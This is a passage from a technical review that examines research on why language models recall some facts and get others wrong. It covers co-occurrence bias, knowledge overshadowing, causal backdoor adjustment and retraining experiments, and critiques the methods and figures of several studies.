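If the right answer is Paris, for example, two of the five wrong cities, London and Leeds, co-occur with the player more often than Paris does. A wrong answer chosen at random is one of these two 40% of the time. A wrong answer chosen in proportion to popularity is one of them 80% of the time, because they have 60 of the 75 percentage points of popularity that remain when Paris is excluded. Both methods produce a gradient from 0% to 100% without using any information about the player.

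In general, if each rival r has weight w(r), the expected rate for a fact with subject s and right object o is

expected rate = [sum of w(r) over rivals with c(s, r) > c(s, o)] / [sum of w(r) over all rivals]

Setting every w(r) to 1 makes errors random, while setting w(r) to c(r), the number of documents that mention r, makes popular answers more likely as errors. A better weight might be the probability the model assigns to r when the prompt contains the relation but no particular subject, since this would reflect any preference for typical answers to that kind of question.

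An observed rate well above the expected one would be evidence of co-occurrence bias. Suppose a model makes 100 independent errors on facts like the one in the Paris row, where popularity predicts a rate of 80%. The count would have a standard deviation of about 4, so 83 biased errors would mean little, but 95 would be strong evidence. On facts like the one in the Ghent row, even 100 out of 100 would exceed the expected rate by only 2 points. The bias is therefore hardest to detect on the rarest facts, where Kang and Choi found their most striking figure. Their middle rows would be more useful, but they compared GPT-J's answers only with the right object, not with the other candidates.

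Shuffling the answers would avoid having to choose weights. All of a model's wrong answers for a relation such as birthplace could be reassigned at random among the subjects it got wrong, and the rate of biased cases computed again. Each object would occur as often as before, so the rate would stay about the same if the model merely tended to output common objects regardless of the subject. If the rate dropped, the errors must depend on the subject. A drop would not refute the retrieval account, since a failed lookup can also end in a guess that depends on the subject.

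### Finetuning on less biased facts

Kang and Choi also tried to remove the bias by finetuning. All the finetuned models except the smallest memorized most of the facts in the finetuning set, but they did worse on facts that are rare in the Pile. The models saw every fact equally often in three passes over the finetuning data, so the difference must come from earlier training. Rare facts could be harder to learn because of a strong competing object, or common facts could be easier because the models had already seen them more often in the Pile.

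To make the finetuning data less biased, they discarded the 10%, 30% or 50% of facts with the highest co-occurrence shares in each relation, and compared this with discarding the same number at random. When half the facts were removed, GPT-J finetuned on the "debiased" data recalled more of the rare facts in the original finetuning set than GPT-J finetuned on the randomly filtered data, but fewer of the common facts. On the test facts, the two models did about equally well at every level of co-occurrence.

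The debiased model probably gained on rare facts mainly because it was trained on more of the ones in the test, rather than because of any change in bias. Kang and Choi tested both models on the full original set. The debiased training set kept all the low-share facts from that set and fewer of the common ones, while random filtering discarded half of the low-share facts.

Performance on the test facts is a fairer measure, but it is hard to interpret. One might expect the debiased data to help if GPT-J had stored those facts and co-occurrence bias was hiding them, but removing the bias could not supply facts the model had never stored. The lack of improvement is therefore mild evidence against a general bias that is easy to train away.

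### Popular wrong options in multiple-choice questions

More recent work uses multiple-choice questions, so researchers can vary how popular the wrong answers are. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, built 12,210 questions from four existing sets. GPT-4o generated 20 wrong answers for each question, and the researchers measured popularity by Wikipedia page views. They made six versions of each question. Five keep the original right answer and vary the wrong ones, and in the sixth the right answer is "None of the above". In the "popular trap" version, the three wrong options are the most popular candidates, and all are more popular than the right answer. The researchers tested 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

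They report a correlation of −0.89 for one model between choosing correctly and the popularity of the option chosen, and an average of −0.88 across the 22 models and four question sets. But in this version the right answer is always the least popular option, so every wrong choice is more popular than the right one. If popularity is ranked from 1 to 4 within each question, a model that guessed at random would get a correlation of about −0.77. A model that got 43.8% right, the actual average, and otherwise chose at random among the wrong options would get about −0.91. The reported correlations are therefore not evidence that models prefer popular options. Neither is the finding that, on questions a model could answer without options, 99.8% of errors were choices of an option more popular than the right answer.

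Accuracy is a better measure. If models favor popular options, accuracy should fall when the wrong options become more popular. Accuracy averaged 42.5% with randomly chosen wrong options and 43.8% in the popular trap, across the 22 models and four question sets. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some famous options are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question, which could hide the effect. But when they checked, GPT-4o rated the more popular options as slightly more plausible. In another version, with one very popular wrong option and two of medium popularity, accuracy was 40.1%, which is 2.4 points lower than with randomly chosen options.

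They also compare the trap with a "reverse" version, in which the wrong options are less popular than the right one. About 29% of the errors in the trap were on questions that the same model answered correctly in the reverse version. Abdallah and colleagues take this as proof that the model could recall the answer and that popularity caused the error. But average accuracy was almost the same in the two versions (43.8% and 43.3%), so models must have answered about as many questions correctly in the trap but wrongly in the reverse version. The comparison shows that changing the options changes many answers, but not that popularity is the reason. The researchers also used the random options in the reverse version whenever they could not find three less popular ones, which weakens the comparison.

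Another measure is how often a model chooses one of the two most popular options. In the trap, the average was 53.6%, compared with the 37.5% expected if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. Ties in the popularity scores seem a likelier explanation for this gap than a preference for popular options, since several tied options could all count as being in the top two. The third wrong option was chosen only 2.6% of the time on average. On one question set, Gemma 3 1B chose it 2.5% of the time and the right answer 24.8% of the time, about what guessing would give. A preference for popularity should have made the right answer the rarest choice, because it is the least popular option.

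Two other results are better evidence. The first comes from the version where the right answer is "None of the above" and the other options are one very popular wrong answer and two unpopular ones. Models chose the popular answer 34% of the time and the correct option 11%, which leaves 55% for the two unpopular answers, or about 27% each. Since all three named answers are wrong, the difference between 34% and 27% suggests a modest preference for popular options.

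The researchers also tested stronger models on 874 questions that each require combining several facts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 65.1% with random wrong options, 58.7% in the popular trap and 67.3% in the reverse version. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.8%, 55.4% and 64.6%. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, fell from 70.1% to 64.5% in the trap. These drops are large enough to take seriously, but it is unclear why the small open models did not show them.

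Even these results concern objects that are popular in general. Page views do not measure how often an answer option appears with the person or place in the question, so the study cannot show that models tend to choose wrong answers that co-occur with the subject.

### Knowledge overshadowing

A wrong answer is easier to interpret when researchers know that the model has trained on the right one. Experiments on "knowledge overshadowing" ensure this by putting both the common and the rare facts into the training data. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term. A prompt often contains more than one condition, and overshadowing occurs when the model answers as if one of them were missing. If the model ignores B in a prompt with conditions A and B, then p(answer | A, B) is approximately p(answer | A).

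For example, when they asked OLMo 7B for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. In the model's training corpus, Dolma, they counted 431 mentions of the male version of this description and none of the female version. Their later paper, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a model that names Kim Jong Un as a famous singer in North Korea. The model seems to have produced a name that often co-occurs with "North Korea", with "singer" having little effect on the answer. These examples were selected as illustrations, so they do not show how often such errors occur.

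The 2024 experiments measured a rate. Zhang and colleagues finetuned five models on question-and-answer pairs about invented facts, with 10, 25, 50 or 100 examples of the common kind for each example of the rare kind. In the location task, the model might learn that many events happened in one city and a few in another. The researchers then asked about the rare kind and calculated

relative hallucination rate = p(common answer | question about the rare kind) / p(common answer | question about the common kind)

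A rate of 100% means that the words distinguishing the two kinds of question don't affect how often the model gives the common answer. This gives the measure a clear reference point, which the error count for GPT-J lacks.

| Task | Llama 2 7B, 10:1 | Llama 2 7B, 100:1 | Mistral 7B, 10:1 | Mistral 7B, 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of an event | 45.7% | 70.5% | 36.6% | 59.4% |
| Location of an event | 51.2% | 74.4% | 49.8% | 70.5% |
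| Gender of a person | 57.8% | 68.2% | 50.6% | 75.3% |
| Questions with "not" | 72.7% | 83.0% | 73.6% | 88.3% |
| Random tokens | 78.5% | 100.0% | 74.3% | 100.0% |

The rate rises with the imbalance in every task. This is good evidence that a common answer can displace a rarer one that the model has trained on, at least when that training was limited.

The part of the prompt that the model ignores differs between tasks, however. In the location task, every example asks "Where did this event happen?", and only the description of the event varies. A model that gives the common city for every event uses the relation but not the subject, which is the opposite of what the association account predicts. The time and gender tasks have the same structure, so the wrong answers there are also ones that are common overall. The task with "not" is closer to the association account, because the model answers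 "who is not a renowned physicist" as if the "not" were absent. The random tokens have no subject or relation.

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on fewer than 20 million random tokens and fitted a simple law to the results. If P is the ratio of common to rare examples, the relative hallucination rate is

R(P) = α log(P / P꜀)

where α and P꜀ are constants that depend on the setup. Each doubling of the imbalance therefore adds the same amount, whether from 2:1 to 4:1 or from 50:1 to 100:1. The line can only hold over a limited range, since the rate for random tokens had already reached 100% in the earlier experiments.

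They found the same logarithmic pattern for relative length, which is the total length of the shared and distinguishing words divided by the length of the distinguishing words. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", they count six shared tokens and one distinguishing token, which gives (6 + 1) / 1 = 7. The model neglects the distinguishing words more often as the shared part gets longer. This could matter for factual questions in which one word, such as "born" or "died", specifies the relation.

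The law also predicts more overshadowing in larger models, but the evidence for this is less convincing. In the 2024 experiments with random tokens, the average rate for Pythia models was 77.3% at 160 million parameters, 78.4% at 1.4 billion and 82.1% at 2.8 billion. Rates varied more between model families, which differ in more than size. Ye and colleagues found that the gap between frequent and rare entities was narrower in larger OLMo 2 models, so a result from small sets of artificial data may not carry over to ordinary training.

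An overshadowed fact may still be present in the model. Zhang and colleagues took the model's log probabilities for the full prompt and subtracted those for the same prompt without the neglected word, which favors answers that depend on that word. In the time task at 100:1, this lowered Llama 2's rate from 70.5% to 52.4% without additional training. The neglected word must therefore have had some influence on the probabilities, even in many cases where the common answer came first. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) looks for the source of the competition between common and rare facts by tracing the pathways through attention heads that carry them and how those pathways change during training.

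## Causal estimates made without retraining

The correlation between co-occurrence and accuracy does not show that changing the counts would change a model's answers, because a subject's fame and the number of times the text states the fact rise with the counts. Liu and colleagues nevertheless call fact frequency a "key determinant" of recall based on a correlation. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* makes no causal claims about how exposure to a term affects the model, because training another model on altered text would have cost too much. Elazar and colleagues tried to avoid that cost by estimating the effect from the counts and existing models' answers.

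### Adjusting for a common cause

The method starts from a causal graph, a diagram in which each arrow runs from a variable to something it directly affects. Let X be whether an object is the one that appears most often with the subject in the text, Y whether the model answers with that object, and Z whether the text states that this object is the right answer. If Z affects both X and Y, the graph contains the path X ← Z → Y. This is called a "backdoor" path because it starts with an arrow pointing into X, and it makes X and Y correlate even if X has no effect on Y.

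The causal question is how often the model would give the object if someone set X by intervention, written P(Y | do(X)). If Z blocks every backdoor path, and X does not itself affect Z, the backdoor adjustment gives the answer from observed data:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

In other words, one compares cases with the same Z, then averages the results, weighting each result by how common its value of Z is overall. The following example uses invented counts for 1,000 subject-object pairs.

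| Does the text state the fact? | Most frequent companion? | Pairs | Model gives the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 300 | 240 (80%) |
| Yes | No | 100 | 70 (70%) |
| No | Yes | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| No | No | 500 | 50 (10%) |

Without adjustment, the model gives the object in 260 of 400 cases (65%) when it is the subject's most frequent companion and in 120 of 600 (20%) when it is not, a difference of 45 points. The text states the fact for 400 of the 1,000 pairs, so the rates for stated and unstated facts are weighted by 0.4 and 0.6. The adjusted rates are 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 44% and 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 10% = 34%. Being the most frequent companion therefore adds 10 points, and the other 35 arise because the text states the fact more often for the most frequent companions.

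Someone who had not recorded Z could have calculated only the 45 points. *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025) rejects the backdoor adjustment for this reason. It treats bias inside the model as an unobservable common cause and uses front-door adjustment instead.

### Three heuristics in BERT-type models

Elazar and colleagues drew their graph by hand and revised it until they agreed. In it, the true triples determine how often two names appear together. The triples, these counts and the available phrasings produce the training sentences, which shape the model. The model and the prompt produce the answer. The researchers used the graph to work out what to adjust for when testing three heuristics.

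| Heuristic | What the model would do | Variables in the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Repeat the object from a sentence it trained on word for word | Phrasing, triple, co-occurrence count |
| Phrasing and object | Give the object most common with that phrasing, whatever the subject | Whether the exact sentence is in the text |
| Subject and object | Give the object most common with that subject, whatever the relation | Co-occurrence count |

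They took facts from the T-REx part of LAMA, with several phrasings for each relation, and counted how often each fact's subject and object appeared in the same sentence in Wikipedia and a collection of books. They sorted these counts into five bins, from "0 or 1" to "more than 1,000". The model could choose only among objects that are correct for some subject of the same relation.

To test whether models ignore the relation, they also wrote 194 "anti-patterns", prompts that ask for the same type of object but probably have a different answer. For example, "Safari is a product of ___" expresses the developer relation, and "Safari was sold to ___" is an anti-pattern. For each prompt, they compared the two objects that appear most often with the subject. For Safari, these were Apple (269 sentences) and Google (256).

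All 32 models fill in masked words using the text on both sides. They are the two original sizes of BERT, 25 BERT-base models trained from different random starting points (the MultiBERTs), four sizes of the BERT variant ALBERT, and one RoBERTa model that Elazar and colleagues trained themselves. The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points.

| Model | Subject and object | Phrasing and object | Exact match |
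|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 18.54 | 12.42 | 2.95 |
| BERT-large | 19.81 | 9.27 | 4.14 |
| MultiBERTs (average) | 17.83 | 9.12 | 3.73 |
| ALBERT-base | 14.51 | 3.10 | 5.38 |
| ALBERT-large | 13.95 | 8.15 | 6.32 |
| ALBERT-xlarge | 15.18 | 6.69 | 4.24 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 16.52 | 6.47 | 4.89 |
| RoBERTa-base | 5.83 | 16.62 | 5.39 |

After the adjustment, BERT-base gives an object about 18.5 percentage points more often when it is the one that co-occurs most often with the subject than when it is not. Elazar and colleagues interpret this as meaning that 18.54% of the model's predictions rest on that co-occurrence. The calculation does not support this stronger claim, because it does not show how the model arrived at any particular answer.

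Model size makes little difference to the subject-object effect. The effect is 1.3 points higher in BERT-large than in BERT-base, while its standard deviation across the MultiBERTs, which are all the same size, is 0.6 points. ALBERT shows no clear trend with size. RoBERTa's effect is only about a third of BERT's even though it trained on the same text, so co-occurrence counts alone do not determine the size of the effect. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from an extra training task on sentence pairs, which BERT and ALBERT have and RoBERTa lacks, but one RoBERTa model is too few to test this.

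The researchers saved 84 checkpoints of RoBERTa, one before training and one after each of 83 passes over the text. Its accuracy on LAMA stayed around 22%. The subject-object effect levelled off after about 20 passes, whereas the exact-match effect stayed near zero for 30 passes and then slowly rose to 5.39 points. Large language models often train on most of their text only once, so this late rise may matter little for them, except for sentences that appear many times in the text.

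### What the subject-object estimate includes

The effect differs greatly between relations, which the averages don't show. For the MultiBERTs, the subject-object effect was 57.7 points for manufacturer, 57.6 for capital and 50.8 for continent, but only 1.9 for place of birth and 0.01 for occupation. Elazar and colleagues introduce their hypothesis with Barack Obama's birthplace, an example from a relation with almost no effect. The effect is strongest for relations where the object that co-occurs most often with the subject is probably the right answer in most cases, as France is for Paris. In those cases, a model that relied on co-occurrence would give the same answer as one that had stored the fact.

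Elazar and colleagues checked for this with an imaginary model that always gives the correct answer. Its subject-object effect was only 0.23 points, which would mean that knowing the facts contributes little to the estimate. They attribute this low figure to the experiment's design but don't explain how, and the figure is hard to reconcile with the procedure they describe. Given the prompt "Paris, the capital of ___", the imaginary model answers "France", the most frequent companion, which should raise the estimate. Kang and Choi found that the most frequent companion is right for about 60% of T-REx facts, so the next most frequent can be right for at most about 40%. The sample rows in the paper don't resolve the question, since one counts the correct answer "Apple" as a match with the most frequent companion, while another does not count "France".

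They also tested models with random weights, and the subject-object effects were all within half a point of zero, so the calculation doesn't produce an effect in every model. This test can't show whether the effect in trained models comes from association or from stored facts, because an untrained model has neither.

The adjustment is also coarse. Paris appears with France in 31,535 sentences and with Germany in 3,042, but both counts fall in the top bin, so the calculation treats them as equal. The graph has no variable for how many sentences state the fact in any wording. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the untestable assumption that they have observed every common cause. They leave to later work a sensitivity analysis, which would estimate how much a hidden common cause could have distorted the results.

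Even a perfect estimate for ordinary prompts would not distinguish between the two accounts of recall, because lowering a co-occurrence count also removes some statements of the fact. The anti-patterns are more informative because they change the relation, but the published effects average over both kinds of prompt. Some anti-patterns are also just negations. A model that completes "Paris is not the capital of ___" with "France" has not accounted for "not", but it may still have used the word "capital".

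### When a guess is a fault

Elazar and colleagues accept that a model may guess from associations when a fact is missing from its training text. They call this a fault only when the text contains the fact, because the model could have learned it. They argue that their test meets this condition because its facts come from a database based on Wikipedia, and the training text of every model they tested included Wikipedia.

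This argument applies to the ordinary prompts but not to most of the anti-patterns. The database contains no answer to "Safari was sold to ___", and the model has to choose from a list of answers to a different question, so "Apple" is a reasonable guess. By the paper's own condition, then, relying on association is often not a fault on the prompts that could best show whether a model ignores the relation. The negations are an exception, since "France" is plainly wrong after "Paris is not the capital of".

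The condition may also be too strict for the ordinary prompts. Elazar and colleagues note that a model may not retain every fact in its training text. If it has not retained a fact, it can do no better than an educated guess. Following an association despite having stored the right answer would be a clearer fault, but showing this requires separate evidence of what the model has stored.

Recent work tries to limit educated guesses through the choice of wrong options. The causal graph in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* has separate paths for facts learned from English text, facts learned from Persian text, and "shallow cues". To block the shallow-cue path, the paper replaces random wrong options with hard ones, such as other Iranian cities when the question is about an Iranian's birthplace. On 500 facts in English, the English-only model's accuracy fell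 from 68.8% with random options to 55.2% with hard ones (chance is 20%). Some of the lost points may reflect partial knowledge, such as knowing someone's country but not their city.

The researchers also tested the same model in Persian, a language it had never trained on. For facts about Persian-related subjects that it had answered correctly in English, it chose the right Persian option 44.2% of the time when the wrong options were random and 29.2% when they were hard. These percentages probably come from a few dozen facts at most, but they suggest that names alone can help a model choose an answer in a language it has hardly learned.

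### Hiding words in the prompt

Another way to avoid retraining is to change the prompt and measure what happens to the answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?*, did this with about 4.8 million test cases built from Wikipedia sentences that match a database triple. They masked the object and then also masked one of four groups of words:

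- the words for the subject and relation, which together determine the object
- the words nearest to the object
- the words with the highest PMI with the object
- randomly chosen words

Each group had the same number of words, on average four out of 23. The model scored 1 if it ranked the right object first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, and 0 below rank 100. The model's dependence on a group is the average drop in this score when the group is masked. For example, if the right object falls from first to fourth, the drop is 0.75.

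| Model | Subject and relation | Nearest words | High-PMI words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (cased) | 0.160 | 0.411 | 0.179 | 0.100 |
| SpanBERT-large | 0.135 | 0.368 | 0.238 | 0.116 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.136 | 0.396 | 0.216 | 0.099 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge (v2) | 0.285 | 0.434 | 0.380 | 0.270 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models depend too much on nearby and co-occurring words and too little on the words that determine the fact. The result for nearby words is weak evidence for this, because those words also give grammatical cues. For example, masking the "in" before a blank removes a clue that the answer may be a place. BERT-large's accuracy fell from 36.9% to 2.7% when the nearest words were masked, and much of that drop probably has little to do with factual knowledge.

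The comparison with co-occurring words has a different problem. About 44% of the words in the subject-and-relation group were also in the high-PMI group, so masking the "co-occurring" words often meant masking the subject. Wikipedia sentences also contain other clues to the answer. In one example, SpanBERT had to restore "England" in a sentence about the hamlet of Drayton, and masking the subject and relation made no difference. The sentence mentions Northamptonshire, which is enough to infer the country. A model can therefore depend little on the subject and relation in a full sentence and still use them when a short prompt contains no other clues.

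Their second result fits the retrieval account better. Li and colleagues took facts that a model had restored correctly in the original sentence and compared its dependence on each group of words with how accurately and consistently it answered short prompts about the same facts. Performance on the prompts rose with dependence on the subject and relation, fell with dependence on nearby words, and had little or no relationship with dependence on high-PMI words. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the facts a model recalls reliably are the ones for which it uses the subject and relation.

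*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar test to newer models. Each question describes a person, and the model chooses between two candidates who both fit part of the description. The researchers replaced one keyword, such as an award or a field of work, with an uninformative average of the model's word representations and measured how far the model's preference between the candidates shifted. The average shift was 0.45 for 454 wrong answers and 0.50 for 612 right ones, so right answers depended on single keywords at least as much as wrong ones did.

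Tong and colleagues also asked the model to describe each candidate and counted how often it mentioned the keyword. The mention rates for the two candidates differed by 34 percentage points on questions the model had answered wrongly and by 32 on those it had answered correctly, which suggests that a strong association is not in itself a sign of error. Pairs of keywords favored opposite candidates more often in wrong answers (19.3% of pairs) than in right ones (13.7%). This is some evidence that errors arise when associations compete.

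### Using the order of the training text

The subject-object estimates of 14 to 20 points for BERT and ALBERT may not apply to current models, which mostly process text from left to right and train on far more of it. Later studies of such models have used other methods, including direct retraining. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) retrained models and found that co-occurrence encourages the learning of facts but does not explain all of it.

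Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, avoid retraining by using the order in which a model trains on its text. They estimate how much training on a sequence helps the model predict that same sequence:

effect = (change in score on sequences it has just trained on) − (change in score on held-out sequences)

If the score rises by 5 points on the trained sequences and by 3 on the held-out ones over the same period, the estimated effect is 2. The method assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the training. This is more plausible than the assumption behind the BERT estimates, because chance decides when a model trains on a given sequence, so the fame of its subject cannot. (Influence functions, which approximate the effect of removing one training example, also avoid retraining, but Lesci and colleagues note that language models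 typically violate their assumptions.)

They applied the method to Pythia, a family of left-to-right models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Larger models memorized sequences more strongly and for longer, while the smallest showed no lasting effect. These results concern whole sequences of about 2,000 tokens, not facts or co-occurrence counts.

One could adapt the design to rare facts by comparing facts whose documents all fall between two checkpoints with facts whose documents come later. This would remove much of the confounding with fame, but it would not separate the effect of statements of the fact from that of passing mentions. It would not work for well-known facts, because some of their documents would appear between almost any two checkpoints.

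## Experiments that change the training text

Researchers can measure the effect of the text directly by retraining a model on altered text, without assuming that they have observed every common cause of co-occurrence and recall. Retraining is expensive, though. Kandpal and colleagues trained a fairly large model twice, but most later experiments use small models or add a few new facts to an existing model.

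### Removing the relevant documents

Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web text. They sorted TriviaQA questions into groups by their number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and drew 100 questions from each group. They then deleted every relevant document for these questions, which removed about 30% of C4, and trained a second model on the rest. They trained each model for one pass through its text.

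The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and only slightly worse on those that had few. Kandpal and colleagues show the drop in a graph but don't state its size in the text. The first model already answered few of the questions about rare facts correctly, so it had little accuracy to lose, and the small drop does not mean that documents matter less for those facts.

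The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. To account for this, Kandpal and colleagues looked only at the questions whose documents they had removed, but a weaker model would do worse on those questions too. It would have been better to train the second model on C4 with a random 30% removed, or to subtract the drop on similar questions whose documents stayed in. Still, a slight overall decline probably can't explain a large drop on the best-documented questions, so the experiment is good evidence that the documents cause recall.

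The experiment does not separate the effect of sentences that state the fact from the effect of passing mentions, and the deletion must also have removed many other facts about the same people and places. A cleaner test would delete only the sentences that state the fact. If accuracy fell just as far, then passing mentions of the subject and object together would contribute little to recall.

### Adding new facts a known number of times

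Researchers who write the facts themselves know exactly how often the model trains on them. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the training of partly trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They added passages about invented entities to the training text, such as a government of Mars led by someone called Zorgon. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or in a new paraphrase each time. At every step, they measured the log probability of the right phrase in three kinds of test sentence: a sentence copied from the passage, a paraphrase of that sentence, and a sentence that combined information from several parts of the passage.

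The log probability rose right after each exposure and then fell as the model trained on other text. Chang and colleagues measured forgetting by the share of the gain that remained t steps after the last peak:

retained share = (log probability after t steps − log probability before the first exposure) / (log probability at the peak − log probability before the first exposure)

The retained share fell roughly in a straight line against log t, so each doubling of the time cost about the same amount. (They call this a power law, but a straight line against log t is a logarithmic one.)

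A simple calculation shows why this pattern would favor frequent facts. Let each exposure add one unit of log probability, and let the model keep a fraction r of its total gain until the next exposure. After many exposures, the gain approaches

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

This is 10 units if r is 0.9, 2 if r is 0.5, and 1 if r is 0. A frequent fact has shorter gaps between exposures and therefore a higher r, so its advantage is larger than one would expect from a single exposure.

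Chang and colleagues propose a "learnability threshold", a gap between exposures to a fact so long that the whole gain from one exposure disappears before the next. If the gaps were longer than this, a model would never learn the fact, however long it trained. They estimated the threshold by extending their fitted lines to the point where the gain would reach zero, and they note that the real threshold may differ. The OLMo 2 models that Ye and colleagues tested also seem to have retained something about entities that appeared only once, which is hard to reconcile with a strict threshold.

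The immediate gain was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one, but it was no larger late in training than early on. This suggests that a bigger model learns more from each exposure, while a longer training run helps mainly by providing more exposures.

These results do not show that the model learned a specific fact. Each inserted passage adds a co-occurrence as well as a statement, and the experiments measure only the log probability of the right phrase. That probability would also rise if the model had merely learned to expect all the names in a passage near each other. Comparing the right phrase with other phrases from the same passage would help rule this out.

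In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied why larger models do better on rare material. They trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text into which they had inserted examples of two artificial tasks, at fixed rates ranging from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. Each example consists of two arbitrary tokens and a label. In one task the label depends on a hidden ordering of the tokens, and in the other on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Larger models learned the tasks from less frequent examples than smaller models did.

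They also varied the spacing while keeping the total number of examples the same, by inserting N examples every N batches, with N between 1 and 100. The model learned less well when the gaps were long. A model could therefore learn two facts that appear equally often in the corpus to different degrees if the documents for one are bunched together.

Huang and colleagues argue that small models fail at a rare task because training on common text overwrites what they learned about it, not because they lack the capacity to store it. As evidence, they identified the neurons most involved in the ordering task and measured how closely updates from ordinary text aligned with the direction that would improve that task. In the 20-million-parameter model, the cosine similarity averaged 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.09, so updates from ordinary text often happened to move these neurons along that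 direction. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average was almost exactly zero, with a standard deviation of 0.02.

This would help explain why the gap between frequent and rare entities was narrower in the larger OLMo 2 models, but the tasks differ from recalling facts about entities. Each task follows a rule, so every example helps the model with all the others, and the researchers could test it on pairs of tokens it had never trained on. A model can't work out Dante's birthplace from other people's birthplaces. Overwriting may therefore do more damage to facts, since a model can relearn a forgotten fact only from text about that fact.

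### Direct and indirect statements of a fact

Even with the same amount of training, a model may learn different things from different kinds of text. Zhang and colleagues tested this by inventing 20 countries, each with a capital that is famous for an animal. This gave 40 facts, such as (Andoria, capital, Copperton) and (Copperton, famous for, lion). They finetuned Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 7B on one of two texts.

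The "Narrative" text states each fact directly in ten wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton". The "Referencing" text only implies it. One of its three templates assigns colors to four cities, with green for Copperton, and then says that the capital city of Andoria is green. The other two are multiple-choice questions answered with a letter. The wrong cities, colors and letters vary at random.

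After finetuning, the models answered five kinds of question:

- direct: which animal is Copperton famous for?
- multiple choice: the same question with four options
- reversed: which city is famous for its lion?
- comparison: which of two cities' famous animals runs faster?
- chained: which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for?

| Accuracy (%) | Llama 3 8B, Narrative | Llama 3 8B, Referencing | Gemma 7B, Narrative | Gemma 7B, Referencing |
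|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95.0 |
| Multiple choice | 58.2 | 98.8 | 53.1 | 98.8 |
| Reversed | 52.5 | 97.5 | 49.9 | 92.5 |
| Comparison | 65.0 | 84.0 | 55.0 | 68.0 |
| Chained | 38.8 | 92.5 | 36.2 | 81.2 |

The larger Llama model did no better with the Narrative text, scoring 42.5% on multiple choice and 35.0% on chained questions. In the negation test, models trained on the Narrative text gave the right object nearly the same probability whether or not the sentence contained "not", while the probabilities differed for models trained on the Referencing text. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models learn mostly co-occurrence from direct statements, and "true factual associations" from indirect ones.

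The multiple-choice result is the least convincing. Two of the three Referencing templates are multiple-choice questions, and according to the paper's appendix, training on one of them makes the multiple-choice test meaningless. The researchers also chose the learning rate and number of training passes that gave the best multiple-choice scores. The chained and reversed questions are better evidence because neither type appears in the training templates. The Narrative text also names the two entities in both orders, so a lack of practice in one direction can't fully explain the low scores on the reversed questions.

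Zhang and colleagues report a smaller advantage on real facts. They finetuned Llama 3 8B on recent additions to Wikipedia from the MQuAKE-T test set. Accuracy on chained questions was 27.4% before finetuning, 61.3% after training on direct statements and 74.6% after training on the Referencing versions. Accuracy on single facts was about 98% after training on either version.

It is less clear that the Referencing text removes co-occurrence. Zhang and colleagues say that within one passage the wrong cities appear with Andoria as often as Copperton does. But Copperton appears in every passage about Andoria's capital, while the other cities vary. If the three wrong cities are drawn at random from the other 19, each appears in about 16% (3/19) of those passages. Copperton would therefore have the highest joint count with Andoria over all passages, as it would in the Narrative text.

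The Narrative and Referencing texts require the model to predict different words. In the Narrative text, it can learn to produce "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is". In the Referencing text, it has to work out which of the listed cities is the capital and then give that city's color or letter. The chained questions also require using one fact to find another piece of information, so the Referencing models may do better because they have practiced this rather than because they have learned a different kind of knowledge.

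#### Where the changes are, and how to undo some of them

Zhang and colleagues looked for the two kinds of knowledge in the model's layers, the successive stages through which it processes text. They reset finetuned layers to their original values, a few more at a time, and measured how accuracy changed. Accuracy on direct questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers for the Narrative text, but on changes in the lowest third for the Referencing text. Multiple-choice accuracy depended on changes in the lowest third for both texts.

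This suggests that the two texts usually change different parts of the model, but it doesn't mean the lower layers can hold only the more flexible kind of knowledge. When Zhang and colleagues finetuned only about the lowest third of Llama 3 8B on the Narrative text, the model still answered 100% of direct questions correctly but only 51.2% of multiple-choice ones. They accept that the lower layers will learn co-occurrence if no other layers can change.

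Active forgetting, a method based on the layer results, finetunes a model on direct statements, resets the upper two-thirds of its layers, and then finetunes the whole model again on the same text. The idea is that once a model predicts the text as well as it can, no error remains to drive further learning. Resetting the upper layers brings back some of the error, so the lower layers can continue to learn.

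| Llama 3 8B, accuracy (%) | Ordinary finetuning | Active forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, multiple choice | 58.2 | 71.3 |
| Invented facts, chained | 38.8 | 51.2 |
| MQuAKE-T, chained | 61.3 | 66.2 |
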